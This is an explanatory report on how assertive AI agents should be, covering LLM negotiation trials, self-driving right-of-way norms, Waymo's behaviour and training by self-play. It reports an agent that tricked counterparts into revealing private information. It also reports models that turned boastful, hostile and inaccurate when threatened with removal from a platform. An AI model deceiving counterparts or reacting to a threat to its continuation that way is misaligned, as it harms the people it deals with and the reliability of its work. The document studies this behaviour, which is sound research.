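An agent can gain more from each completed deal and still do worse overall. In an invented example, a firm agent gains 55 per deal but reaches a deal in only 60% of talks, so it averages 0.6 × 55 = 33 per talk. A softer agent gains 40 per deal and reaches a deal in 90% of talks, so it averages 0.9 × 40 = 36. A manager who looks only at signed contracts will prefer the firm agent. That comparison also favours firmness because the counterparts who accept a firm agent's terms tend to be those with the most room to concede.

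Which agent is better depends on what happens when talks fail. If each agent has an alternative worth 10, both average 37. If the alternative is worth more than 10, the firm agent comes out ahead. In the competition, agents that failed to agree earned nothing in the furniture talks and 500 points in the contract talks, where a deal brought each side more than 2,000 points on average. Agents therefore lost a lot when talks failed, which favoured those that reached deals.

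MIT Sloan describes an extreme case, an agent called "The Art of the Deal" that was told to use ruthless tactics and disregard fairness. Other agents routinely walked away from it, and it struggled to earn much. "Therapist 2.0" was told to build rapport above all else, then use what it learned to extract as much value as it could. It reached deals, earned well and left its counterparts satisfied, so an agent can be warm without giving in.

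After seeing their first results, the 157 participants whose agents the organisers tracked across both rounds made their instructions less warm and more dominant on average, although this was not the direction that led to better results.

One agent in the competition earned well through a tactic that has little to do with either trait, tricking other agents into disclosing private information about their offers. Its counterparts' satisfaction ratings put it in the bottom 12%, which hurt its overall ranking. An agent that reveals its principal's limit loses much of its bargaining position, however warm or firm it is.

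The organisers' estimates have limits. Warmth and dominance together explained at most about 1% of the variation in what agents earned in individual negotiations. Agents started every negotiation with no memory of earlier ones, so a ruthless agent couldn't acquire a bad reputation. The agents themselves also gave the satisfaction ratings. When the organisers had a model rate 228 other negotiations from the point of view of people who had taken part, its ratings correlated with the people's own at 0.58, so they are useful but can't replace ratings from people.

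Participants also chose their own styles, so warm instructions may have differed from cold ones in other ways that mattered, such as telling the agent to accept any reasonable offer. *Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) is a research plan with no results of its own. It proposes experiments that would set warmth and dominance directly, pair agents at every combination of levels, and switch an agent's style partway through the talks. Vaccaro and Curhan caution that raising warmth from 60 to 70 may not change behaviour as much as raising it from 70 to 80, and that the effects may differ between models.

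Research on people gives some reason to expect a similar split between closing deals and getting good terms. Vaccaro and Curhan cite one study in which communicating warmly worsened economic results when haggling over a price, and another in which showing positive emotion made deals more likely.

### Models compared with people

Vaccaro and Curhan also summarise two studies from 2026 that compare models with people. Qian and colleagues had people, language models and agents that update beliefs by Bayes' rule play bargaining games with several players. Groups of people and groups of models produced similar total gains, but the models made cautious proposals that others usually accepted, while people asked for more and were refused more often. Kirshner and colleagues studied bargaining over supply contracts and found that models behaved much like people but reached deals more often.

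In both findings, the models resemble the softer agent in the invented example, but this doesn't establish that they conceded too much. A cautious proposal is sensible when failing to agree would do serious harm, and the similar totals in the first study suggest that caution didn't reduce the groups' total gains. Individual players may still have gained less than they could have, since a bargainer whose offers nearly always succeed could perhaps have asked for more.

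*LLM Rationalis?* compared how people and four leading models of 2025 negotiated, both in conversation and by exchanging only numbers, with and without information about the market. Six further scenarios gave one side more power than the other. People adapted to the situation and inferred the other side's position, while the models settled on extreme points within the range of possible agreements and stayed there regardless of their leverage. The paper also found that more capable models did not negotiate better.

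A model with that habit could appear too soft in one trial and too firm in another, depending on which end of the range it favoured. Both errors would come from failing to respond to the counterpart.

### A shop that gave too much away

The clearest examples of models conceding too much come from *Project Vend* (2025), in which Anthropic had one of its Claude models run a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The agent chose the stock, set prices and dealt over Slack with customers, who were Anthropic employees.

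The shop lost money in the first phase, which used Claude Sonnet 3.7. Customers persuaded the agent to issue many discount codes, and it let others use those codes to reduce prices it had already quoted. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube. When an employee pointed out that nearly all its customers qualified for its 25% staff discount, the agent announced a plan to abolish discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

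Anthropic speculated that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. But some of the losses occurred because the agent quoted prices for metal cubes without researching what they cost, so it could sell at a loss without knowing that it was making a concession. Telling it to bargain harder would not have given it that cost information.

The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5, with better tools. The agent could now see what it had paid for each item, and its instructions required it to check prices and delivery times before answering a request. Anthropic also added a second agent as its manager, to set targets and control discounts. Discounts then fell by about 80%, and the number of items given away halved.

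However, the manager was not very strict. It refused more than a hundred requests to treat customers leniently but approved about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and both can cost more than discounts. For example, on a hypothetical $10 item, avoiding eight 20% discounts saves $16, but two extra refunds lose $20.

Loss-making weeks largely disappeared in the second phase, but Anthropic suggests this may have happened despite the manager, which ran on the same underlying model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. Anthropic gives more credit to the compulsory checks, and says firmer instructions also reduced unwise discounts. Customers had also begun to tire of pressing for deals, so the improvement doesn't measure how well the later agent would have resisted the pressure the first one faced. The trial also didn't isolate the effect of helpfulness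 training, which would require comparing models that differ only in that training.

### A market where agents bought and sold

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to sell, what they might buy and how they wanted their agents to bargain. Each employee had $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals on Slack without consulting anyone. In the version where employees exchanged the actual goods afterward, the agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

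Anthropic ran three other versions of the market for comparison. In two of the four, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. These differences were substantial, since the median price was $12.

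They also depended partly on which deals the agents found. Anthropic assigned the models at random in the mixed markets, but the agents chose their own trading partners. Anthropic notes that the estimates could overstate Opus's bargaining advantage if Opus was better at finding opportunities.

Some of Haiku's losses look like concessions and others like poor opening prices. For example, an Opus agent asked $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers showed interest. A Haiku agent asked $40 for the same ruby and accepted $35. Of the $30 difference, $20 came from Opus's higher opening price, $5 from the competing bids Opus received, and $5 from Haiku lowering its price.

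The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated deals by Opus agents 4.05 on average and deals by Haiku agents 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them. A principal's satisfaction is therefore a poor way to detect an agent that concedes too much.

Participants asked for very different negotiating styles. One wanted his agent to seem nice to his colleagues, and another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether items sold or on how much buyers paid. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but they had also set asking prices about $26 higher. After Anthropic adjusted for asking prices, the difference was about $1 and not significant.

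This doesn't show that style is irrelevant. Anthropic's figures for buyers imply a margin of error of roughly $4 either way, so an effect as large as the advantage of having Opus could easily have gone undetected. The MIT competition had tens of thousands of negotiations per scenario, enough to detect small effects of style, whereas the four markets produced 782 sales. The participants in those markets were also colleagues in a friendly experiment, and their agents had little reason to break off a negotiation.

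The trial also exposed a different kind of misreading. One agent bought its principal a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. It had judged his taste correctly but missed that he didn't need another. The agents never checked with their principals, so nobody could correct the mistake before the deal closed.

### When winning becomes the goal

Unlike the generous shopkeeper, models under pressure to win can become overly competitive. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025), models proposed answers to a shared task over several rounds. In the competitive version, each model was told that there would be one winner and that the loser would "be removed from the platform". Another model graded the answers for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims and personal attacks, and these grades were combined into an *over-competition* score.

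With four leading models of the time, the threat raised that score from 0.25 to 1.15 on open research questions and from 0.27 to 1.18 on persuasive essays. On questions with a definite answer, it rose only from 0.07 to 0.19. The factual accuracy score for the essays also fell from 0.50 to 0.26, and the models increasingly drifted off topic.

Ma and colleagues then added a judge that commented on each round against set criteria such as correctness and clarity. Over-competition fell to 0.55 on the research questions and 0.71 on the essays, and factual accuracy partly recovered. But on the questions with a definite answer, the models were right 10% of the time with the judge and 20% without it. The researchers suggest the judge discouraged the guesses that hard searches sometimes need.

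In these debates, the models had no price to concede or deal to lose. The results show that a threat in the instructions can make models boastful and hostile, but not that a negotiating agent under the same threat would refuse good offers. The MIT competition partly links this behavior to failed negotiations, because more dominant agents had longer conversations there, and longer conversations were more likely to end in an impasse.

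### Working out the other side's limit

An agent can be warm or firm without forming any belief about its counterpart's type. To tell whether it has formed one, an observer needs a case where the counterpart's reaction should lead the agent to make a different offer than its usual style would produce.

Suppose a seller has no use for a chair, can make one more offer, and thinks the buyer's limit is equally likely to be $90 or $120. Asking $90 guarantees a sale, which is better than asking $110, which gets a sale only half the time and so earns $55 on average. Then the buyer mentions that a local shop charges $120 for a similar chair. If buyers with the higher limit say this half the time and buyers with the lower limit say it one time in 20, the chance that this buyer has the higher limit is 91% by Bayes' rule. Asking $110 now earns $100 on average, so the seller should raise the price, although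 a seller that merely follows a conciliatory style will lower it.

In one transcript from the MIT competition, the seller of a chair lowered its price from $100 to $80. Its instructions scored 95 for warmth and 20 for dominance. After it opened at $100, the buyer replied that a local store had a similar chair for $120. This was presumably the buyer's alternative if the talks failed, which was a reason to ask for a higher price, but the seller dropped to $90. The buyer mentioned the $120 again and proposed $80, and the seller offered $85 before accepting $80.

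The shopkeeper in Project Vend also failed to act when a customer revealed a willingness to pay far more than the usual price. The customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that costs $15 online, and the agent said only that it would keep the request in mind. Its mistake was not bargaining at all, rather than bargaining too softly or too firmly. Customers often teased the agent, so it may have taken the offer as a joke, but it could have checked by asking for payment in advance.

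Even a stronger model may rely on simple rules. In Project Deal, one agent advertised for a bike and said it had up to $100 for the right one. An Opus agent offered it an old folding bike in need of repair for $75. The buyer proposed $55, the seller suggested splitting the difference, and they settled on $65. When a Haiku agent was the seller, the same buyer got the same bike for $38. Splitting the difference uses only the two latest offers and ignores how much the buyer might pay. But it is also a common way to be fair to a colleague, and this buyer may not have valued a bike in need of repair at $100.

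The ruby is better evidence that an agent responded to its counterparts, since the price ended up higher than Opus had asked once several buyers wanted the stone. But rival bids push a price up even if the seller forms no view of what any one buyer would pay.

Instructions can make an agent think about the other side before the talks begin. "NegoMate", the overall winner of the MIT competition, had to reason step by step about its role, the importance of each issue, the terms at which it should walk away and its counterpart's likely priorities. MIT Sloan stresses that an agent can repeat this preparation before every negotiation, which a person could hardly do. NegoMate's success shows that such preparation can help even a small model, but not that the agent revised its first guess about its counterpart's priorities when the counterpart reacted.

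Single transcripts can't show how often models do this, and other evidence suggests that the answer will vary. *Agentic markets* warns that agents built on language models don't necessarily play equilibrium strategies and that their performance depends strongly on their instructions and surroundings. *PieArena*, a benchmark based on business school negotiation exercises, can help test for such variation because it pairs models with copies of themselves, other models and people. A researcher can check whether a model that bargains well with its own copy also does so with a counterpart that reacts differently.

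## How assertive an agent may be

A response model can predict that a pedestrian will step back from a creeping car, but it can't determine whether the car may make her do so. Engineers, lawmakers and cognitive scientists have proposed different norms for deciding this, and four cases help to compare them:

- A hesitant pedestrian leans forward, then back, at an unmarked crossing.
- A blind pedestrian with a white cane stands at the same kerb and can't see what the car is doing.
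- A driver passes a line of cars waiting to merge and pushes in at the front, just ahead of the agent's car.
- A man has to sell his car by tomorrow to avoid eviction. It is worth 8,000 to the agent's principal. In a normal week he would refuse anything below 7,000, but today he would take 5,000.

### Always yielding, or behaving with ordinary competence

An agent that always yields never pushes anyone aside. It stops for both pedestrians, although the blind woman may not realise that a quiet electric car has stopped for her. It lets the queue-jumper in, but everyone waiting behind it also loses a place without having a say. It pays the seller whatever he asks, up to its principal's limit. In the last two cases the agent gives away other people's time and money. Always yielding also invites exploitation and stand-offs.

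Lawmakers often prefer to ask what a careful and competent person would do. A careful and competent driver gives way when in doubt but still gets through junctions, and British examiners mark learners down for undue hesitation as well as for recklessness. This driver would slow early for a hesitant pedestrian, stop for a pedestrian with a white cane, and let in a driver who jumps the queue rather than risk a collision.

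The standard works only to the extent that people agree on what careful driving is. In workshops that the UK government describes in *Automated vehicles* (2026), members of the public often found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous. A driverless car also can't do some of the things a competent driver does, such as catch a pedestrian's eye. And the standard hardly helps with the seller, since competent buyers look for low prices and careful people disagree about whether paying him 5,000 is good bargaining or unfair.

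### Claiming priority within a safe distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, tried to turn the legal duty of care into formulas. Their model, *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, has five rules: do not hit someone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, treat right of way as "given, not taken", be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid an accident if you can without causing another.

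The model gives the smallest safe gap between a car and the one in front as

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B

or zero if the result is negative. Here vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the time the rear car takes to respond. During that time it may accelerate by up to a, and afterwards it brakes by at least b. The front car brakes by at most B. The first two terms are the distance the rear car covers before it responds, the third is its braking distance, and the last is the distance the front car covers while it stops.

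Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres per second, the rear car responds in half a second, a is 2 metres per second squared and b is 5. The safe gap then depends on how hard the car in front might brake:

| Hardest braking expected of the front car (m/s²) | Safe gap |
|---|---|
| 6 | 21 m |
| 8 | 29 m |
| 10 | 34 m |
| No limit | 54 m |

The last row treats the front car as if it could stop instantly, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say would prevent a normal flow of traffic. Assuming a lower limit on the front car's braking lets the rear car follow more closely, but leaves it exposed if the front car brakes harder than assumed. The researchers argue that regulators should set these limits, because the limits determine what a driver may assume about everyone else.

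If the gap becomes too small, the rear car has to brake by at least b once its response time is over. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car that starts from a safe gap and always responds this way will never hit the car in front, provided that car doesn't reverse or brake harder than B. They extend the proof to cars side by side on a multi-lane road, showing that none will collide if all follow the rules. As *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022) points out, the safety proof assumes that other vehicles act responsibly too. The model is therefore meant to keep a car from causing a crash, but it can't keep a car hemmed in on all sides from being hit.

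Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' model is meant to let a car influence other drivers. They reject the idea that a careful car must never do so, because it could then merge only into gaps that would be big enough even if everyone else carried on as before. *A Deontic Logic Analysis of Autonomous Systems' Safety* (2020) turns this into a sixth rule against waiting forever for a perfect gap. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) describes the model as permitting assertive driving but forbidding aggressive driving, and says the line between them depends on what a particular society accepts. For example, a car could move to the edge of its lane to prompt another driver to make room, then change lanes once the driver has done so.

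At the unmarked crossing, the car may creep forward as long as it can still stop short of the pedestrian's path. It needn't open a gap for the queue-jumper, but once he is in front, it has to drop back to a safe distance. At 5 metres per second, with B at 8, that distance is about 5 metres, roughly the length of a car, so another determined driver can get his bonnet into the gap and the car will give way again.

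A safe distance protects the blind pedestrian from being hit, but not from losing her turn to cross. If she hears a car creeping forward and can't tell whether it will stop, she will probably wait, and the formula doesn't account for that. With the seller, there is no distance to measure. The closest equivalent would be a rule that bans lies and threats but allows any price he accepts, so the agent could pay 5,000.

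*A Negotiation-based Right-of-way Assignment Strategy to Ensure Traffic Safety and Efficiency* (2019) objects that the Mobileye model doesn't define right of way or say when it passes from one driver to another. It observes that when there is no more specific rule and no threat of danger, most drivers treat a contested space as belonging to whoever can occupy it faster and more easily. That describes how people drive, but as a norm it would favour cars over pedestrians and reward queue-jumping.

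### Doing what both sides would have agreed to

In 2014, the cognitive scientists Jennifer Misyak and Nick Chater proposed *virtual bargaining*, the theory that people who can't talk to each other often work out what they would agree to if they could, then act as though they had agreed to it. Camara and Fox list virtual bargaining among the game-theoretic methods for deciding who has priority on the road.

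One way to calculate such an agreement is the *Nash bargaining solution*, which John Nash published in 1950. It picks the outcome with the largest product of the two sides' gains over having no agreement. In the earlier game of chicken, a car and a pedestrian who both wait lose 8 seconds each. If the car goes first, it gains 8 seconds and she gains 4, for a product of 32. If she goes first, the gains are reversed and the product is again 32, so the two outcomes tie. If the car is far enough away that letting her cross delays it by only 2 seconds instead of 4, the product when she goes first rises to 6 × 8 = 48, so the car should slow early and let her go.

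The blind pedestrian can't see the car, so she wouldn't agree to anything that required her to react to its movements. The two would more plausibly agree that the car should stop and wait until she has crossed. This is a better answer than the one based on a safe distance, because it accounts for what she can perceive.

Drivers in a queue would presumably agree to take turns, so the queue-jumper has broken that agreement. They would also agree not to enforce it by crashing into people, and to let through someone taking an injured child to hospital. The agent can't tell whether the queue-jumper has such an emergency. It may therefore decline to open a gap for him, but it shouldn't speed up to close one.

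Virtual bargaining can be unfair to the seller. When only money is at stake, Nash's solution sets the price halfway between the two reservation values, which is 7,500 in a normal week but 6,500 today. The threat of eviction lowers the seller's price even though the negotiation is imaginary. The agent could instead imagine a bargain struck before anyone knew he would be desperate, which would bring the price back to 7,500. But choosing that starting point requires a moral judgement that Nash's formula doesn't provide.

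An agent may also imagine an agreement that the other side would never have made, since even agents that do negotiate sometimes fail to agree. In *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (2026), one language-model agent represented automated cars and another represented human-driven ones, and they bargained over how to share the road. In one negotiation, their combined claims fell from 110% of the road in the first round to 105% in the second and 100% in the third, when they agreed. In another, they were still deadlocked after five rounds.

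### What traffic law and safety standards require

Traffic law requires drivers to yield in some situations and to keep moving in others. In California, drivers must yield to pedestrians in a crosswalk, and a blind pedestrian with a white cane or guide dog has the right of way. But drivers there may not go so slowly that they block normal traffic, unless safety or another law requires it. Britain's Highway Code is similar to the Mobileye rule on right of way, since it tells drivers when to give way and states that its rules never give anyone the right of way.

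The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles. These must aim to ensure that self-driving vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and make Britain's roads safer overall. The government published a draft in June 2026, and its consultation closed on 9 September, according to CMS's *UK Government consults on safety principles for automated vehicles*.

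Several of the ten draft principles limit how assertive a car can be. It should behave predictably, signal its intentions clearly, take particular care around the people most at risk in a collision, and respond safely to instructions from the emergency services. It should also avoid disproportionately increasing the risk to any group of road users. Without this last requirement, a car could lower total injuries while putting the blind pedestrian in more danger.

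None of the ten principles expressly requires a car to keep traffic moving, but cars must follow the Highway Code, which tells drivers not to hold up a long queue. The government considered a stricter standard than careful and competent driving, but industry respondents objected that such a standard was undefined and impossible to measure. One respondent also warned that human drivers might become more aggressive around cars that seemed too cautious.

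A United Nations regulation on automated driving similarly requires safety at least equal to that of "a competent and careful human driver". It was still in draft when the UK consultation began, and the UK government expected it to take effect in early 2027 if countries adopted it. Like the British draft, it leaves most questions about who should go first to whoever judges what a careful driver would do.

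### What AI companies ask of their models

Contract law generally forbids a buyer to deceive or threaten a seller, but usually allows a low price. AI companies have added their own rules for agents that deal with third parties.

In its January 2026 constitution for Claude, Anthropic asks Claude to be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation, but not to represent that party's interests. It also expects Claude, like a good professional, not to harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. An agent following these rules could keep quiet about the car being worth 8,000 to its principal, but it couldn't invent a rival seller to frighten the man into lowering his price.

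The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank instructions by who gives them, with OpenAI above developers and developers above users. A message from another agent has no authority of its own, so a counterpart can't order the model to concede. By default, the model should also be honest with people it deals with on a user's behalf, but some instructions can override this, so the seller has somewhat weaker protection than under Anthropic's text.

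Neither company sets a fair price. If the seller mentions the eviction, an agent that may consult its principal can report this and ask whether the principal still wants the lowest price. Some principals would rather pay 7,000 than profit from an eviction, and only they can decide to spend the extra 2,000.

### Waymo's change of style

Waymo has made its cars drive more assertively. Bindley (2025), in *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*, reports that the cars used to hang back at stop signs when someone else arrived at the same time. Chris Ludwick, a Waymo manager, told Bindley that the cars needed to be "confidently assertive" for the company to expand in San Francisco. Ludwick also said that the rules of the road can conflict, as when a delivery truck is stopped in the road. Drivers shouldn't cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct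 traffic. The cars now go around the truck, as a person would.

One regular passenger, who had once been stuck for several minutes behind a double-parked car, welcomed the change. Others complained, including a pedestrian who said that a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had passed the front of it. At a four-way stop, another Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno pulled one over for an illegal U-turn. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a later CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists.

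Only some of these complaints are about assertiveness. The car at the four-way stop was assertive because it went before others had given way. The pedestrian had already crossed in front of the accelerating car, so he didn't lose his turn, though the car left him little margin. Bindley's account of the U-turn mentions a sign that the car ignored, but nobody with a competing claim.

Waymo's safety record is good. The company reported 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, according to Bindley, and more recently 95% fewer serious crashes, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. Researchers at Hunter College reached a much less favourable conclusion. They calculated that Waymo's rate of crashes causing death or serious injury was 1.5 times that of New York's taxis and ride-hailing cars. But the Waymo side of that comparison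 rested on only three crashes, and the researchers have since retracted it because of discrepancies in the city's data, according to an editor's note on Nessen (2026), in *Are Waymo robotaxis actually safer than NYC Uber and taxi drivers?*

These figures don't show whether the assertive style is as safe as the cautious one. The peer-reviewed analysis cited in the UK consultation found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles, but its data end in January 2025, months before the incidents Bindley describes. A proper test would compare the two styles on the same streets. Crash figures also leave out pedestrians who stay on the kerb because a car didn't slow down.

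Starting 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety': California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations*, three Waymos had driven into a construction closure near Burlingame, and another had appeared to try to bypass a police *traffic break*, the rolling roadblock described earlier. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar construction-zone incidents in May. Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* that Waymo then paused freeway trips in its other markets too.

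Waymo also filed two recalls, and Rivers reports that they appear to cover all 4,488 of its vehicles. One concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries. The other concerns people directing traffic by hand, and followed a collision in which a Waymo obeyed an officer's directions but the officer was then briefly hidden from view, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

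Neither recall is clearly about assertiveness. A car that enters a closed lane isn't competing with anyone for priority, and has probably failed to recognize that the lane is closed. A car that loses sight of an officer lacks information it needs. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan likewise attributes the problems to unexpected situations and human directions that the software misinterprets.

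The traffic break is harder to classify. According to Rivers, the car briefly drove onto the shoulder while trying to get past the police, which looks extremely pushy. Hogan says this happened because the software didn't understand what the officers were doing. The car could have been both pushy and confused, and assertiveness makes a misunderstanding more dangerous. An equally confused but timid car would probably have stayed behind the patrol cars, while one trained to get around obstacles looked for a way past.

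The same may apply to school buses. Claims Journal reports that US regulators are investigating why Waymos passed stopped school buses with flashing red lights, mostly after a software update meant to prevent this. Drivers have no right of way to assert there, since the law requires them to stop. But Waymo wants its cars to go around delivery trucks that block the road, and a car that confuses the two situations could dangerously pass a stopped school bus.

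### Objections to assertive agents

An agent that nudges towards someone to see how she reacts uses her to get information without her consent. People do this to one another all the time, and no driver could ask every stranger for permission. But a company with thousands of cars does it far more often than any one person, and profits from what it learns. One reasonable limit is to allow such a movement only if it would be acceptable even if it taught the agent nothing. This could allow a car to creep towards an unmarked crossing at walking pace, but it would rule out braking in front of a driver to find out whether she is looking at her phone, as the car in Sadigh's simulator did.

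Pressure also affects people unequally. Someone who can't see a credible threat faces the risk but gets no warning. A frail person has more to fear from a collision and may give up her turn more often. A company could program its cars to yield to anyone who looks vulnerable, but the cars would miss some vulnerable people. Suppose a city's robotaxis meet 100,000 pedestrians a day, one in 200 is blind, and the cars recognise 95% of white canes. The cars would still treat 25 blind people a day as if they could see. A car can therefore show extra courtesy to people it recognises as vulnerable, but its basic safety margin has to protect those it fails to recognise.

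In negotiations, an agent's loyalty to its principal can conflict with fairness to the counterpart, as it can for human agents. An estate agent works for the seller and may push for a high price, but may not lie about the condition of the roof. This arrangement is fairest when each side has a capable representative or can easily walk away. The man facing eviction has neither advantage, and a buyer's agent that negotiates thousands of purchases could learn to find people like him. A company could reduce this risk by forbidding its agents to search for signs of desperation or use them to set a price, even when a principal asks, though its customers would then miss some bargains.

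Finally, thousands of copies of one policy can change the convention for everyone. In the invented example of the unmarked crossing, half of pedestrians step out in front of a car that stops, and one in five in front of a car that creeps. Pedestrians lose their turn in an extra 0.3% of encounters if one car in a hundred switches from stopping to creeping, and in an extra 30% if every car does. If every car switches, priority on the street passes from pedestrians to cars without any public decision.

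A shared policy is also easier to correct. A regulator can't retrain every human driver, but it can require a company to update its whole fleet. The UK's act requires ministers to report each year on how self-driving vehicles perform, and those reports could include how long pedestrians wait. Regulators would have to watch cautious fleets too, because cars that always yield change the convention in the other direction. Pedestrians who get used to stepping out in front of them may do the same in front of a human driver who doesn't stop.

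## Training an agent to be neither timid nor pushy

A company may decide that its cars should creep forward at an unmarked crossing but never go when it is a blind pedestrian's turn. Its engineers often produce that behaviour by training a *policy* instead of writing rules. A policy is usually a neural network that turns what the agent observes into an action, and how assertive it is depends on the examples and rewards the engineers use.

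### Why common training signals miss

Imitation learning trains a policy to do what people did in recordings. If a recorded driver stopped for a pedestrian, the recording doesn't show how the pedestrian would have reacted if the car had crept forward. The policy also copies the timid and pushy habits of whoever the engineers recorded.

A car penalized only for collisions learns to wait, because it can avoid every collision by never setting off. Rewarding progress gets it moving, but also gives it a reason to go first when it is another driver's turn, if that driver is likely to brake. Reinforcement learning usually *discounts* later rewards, counting them slightly less than earlier ones, so an agent gains by hurrying even when nobody is late. A negotiating agent rewarded only for the terms it wins has a similar reason to push.

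Developers also train language models on human ratings. A rater reading a transcript can see a friendly concession but not the better price the counterpart would have accepted. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) attributes models' failure to walk away from bad deals partly to training that rewards agreeableness. Ratings from the people an agent represents may not correct this, since participants in Anthropic's trial market rated deals made by weaker agents to be as fair as deals made by stronger ones.

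### Self-play with many kinds of driver

In *self-play*, an agent trains against copies of itself. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes a driving policy trained this way at Apple, without any human data. The simulator, GIGAFLOW, put up to 150 road users in each world, and one network controlled them all. A full training run covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one eight-GPU machine.

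The simulator gave each driver different preferences by drawing the weights in its reward at random. Each driver's policy received its own weights but not anyone else's, so it had to cope with cautious and reckless drivers without knowing which was which. The collision term, for example, was

R = −(α + 0.1 × speed)

with α anywhere from 0 to 3. Reaching a goal earned 1 point. With one goal left to reach, a second's delay cost a driver roughly 0.006 points, about half from discounting and half from a small reward for moving. A slow collision was therefore about as bad as 500 seconds of delay for a driver with α at 3, but only 17 seconds for one with α at 0.1.

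Several details discouraged impatience. A small penalty for each moment that passed did not apply while the car stood still, and red lights lasted at most 10 seconds, so drivers who were penalized substantially for running them had no reason to do so. Up to 5% of drivers occasionally failed to see other vehicles, and up to 10% braked sharply for no reason, so the policy couldn't rely on all other drivers to cooperate.

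The table gives the policy's scores out of 100 on three driving benchmarks, none of which it had trained on.

| Benchmark | GIGAFLOW policy | Previous best |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, with hand-designed traffic scenes | 94.7 | 88.3 |
| nuPlan, based on recorded traffic | 93.8 | 92.2 |
| Waymax, based on Waymo recordings | 99.2 | 94.3 |

These scores mainly measure safety, progress and compliance with rules such as stopping at red lights. They don't directly measure how often the car made someone else give up their turn to go.

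*What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen, 2026) followed much of the same recipe on a map of Tartu, Estonia, with networks a tenth of the size. Its policies scored about 30 on a set of CARLA routes where GIGAFLOW's scored 93, and got stuck in 17% of scenarios. Sometimes the car pulled out to pass another vehicle, met oncoming traffic and braked. The oncoming driver braked too, and neither did anything to end the stand-off.

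Sisask and colleagues also tested one policy at crosswalks. It stopped for 39% of pedestrians who were waiting to cross. When the pedestrian was already walking, it stopped in 14% of cases, passed behind her in 71% and cut in front of her in 15%. The reward did not account for whether it was a pedestrian's turn to cross. The pedestrians in training followed fixed paths whatever the cars did, so the policy could not learn that slowing down invites someone to cross.

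### Conventions that only copies share

Agents trained together can settle on conventions that nobody else knows. Sisask and colleagues set up 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road behind a yield line. The cars never collided, but the car on the main road gave way in 59% of the encounters. Hiding the yield line from the cars changed who yielded in only one encounter. Their way of deciding who went first differed from the traffic code, and a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

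Varied preferences don't necessarily solve this problem, because drivers that share a network can also share its conventions. *Other-play*, which Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed in 2020, targets it directly. In their example, two strangers each choose one of ten levers and earn money only if they choose the same one. Nine levers pay 1 and the tenth pays 0.9. Two copies trained together can settle on any of the nine, but if each then meets a separately trained stranger who has done the same, they match one time in nine and earn 0.11 on average. Other-play trains the policy π to maximise

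average over φ of score(π, φ(π))

where φ randomly relabels the interchangeable levers for one partner. An agreement on "the third lever" no longer works, so both learn to choose the only lever that stands out, and earn 0.9.

The equivalent in traffic would be to show one driver a mirror image of the road. The policy then couldn't rely on both drivers swerving left, and would need a cue such as who is closer to the gap. But driving on the right is also an arbitrary convention, and a designer would have to exempt it from the relabelling.

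Population methods train an agent with many separately trained partners. One such method, *fictitious co-play*, also includes versions of those partners saved from earlier in their training, to stand in for less skilled people. The partners vary in skill and habits, but they are all programs trained to maximize the same score, and people may make mistakes that none of them makes.

### Staying close to human driving

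Human data can supply the conventions that self-play misses. Cornelisse and Vinitsky combined human data with self-play in *Human-compatible driving partners through data-regularized self-play reinforcement learning* (2024), but their slow simulator limited them to 200 traffic scenes. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues scaled the approach up to 20 billion simulated steps in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026).

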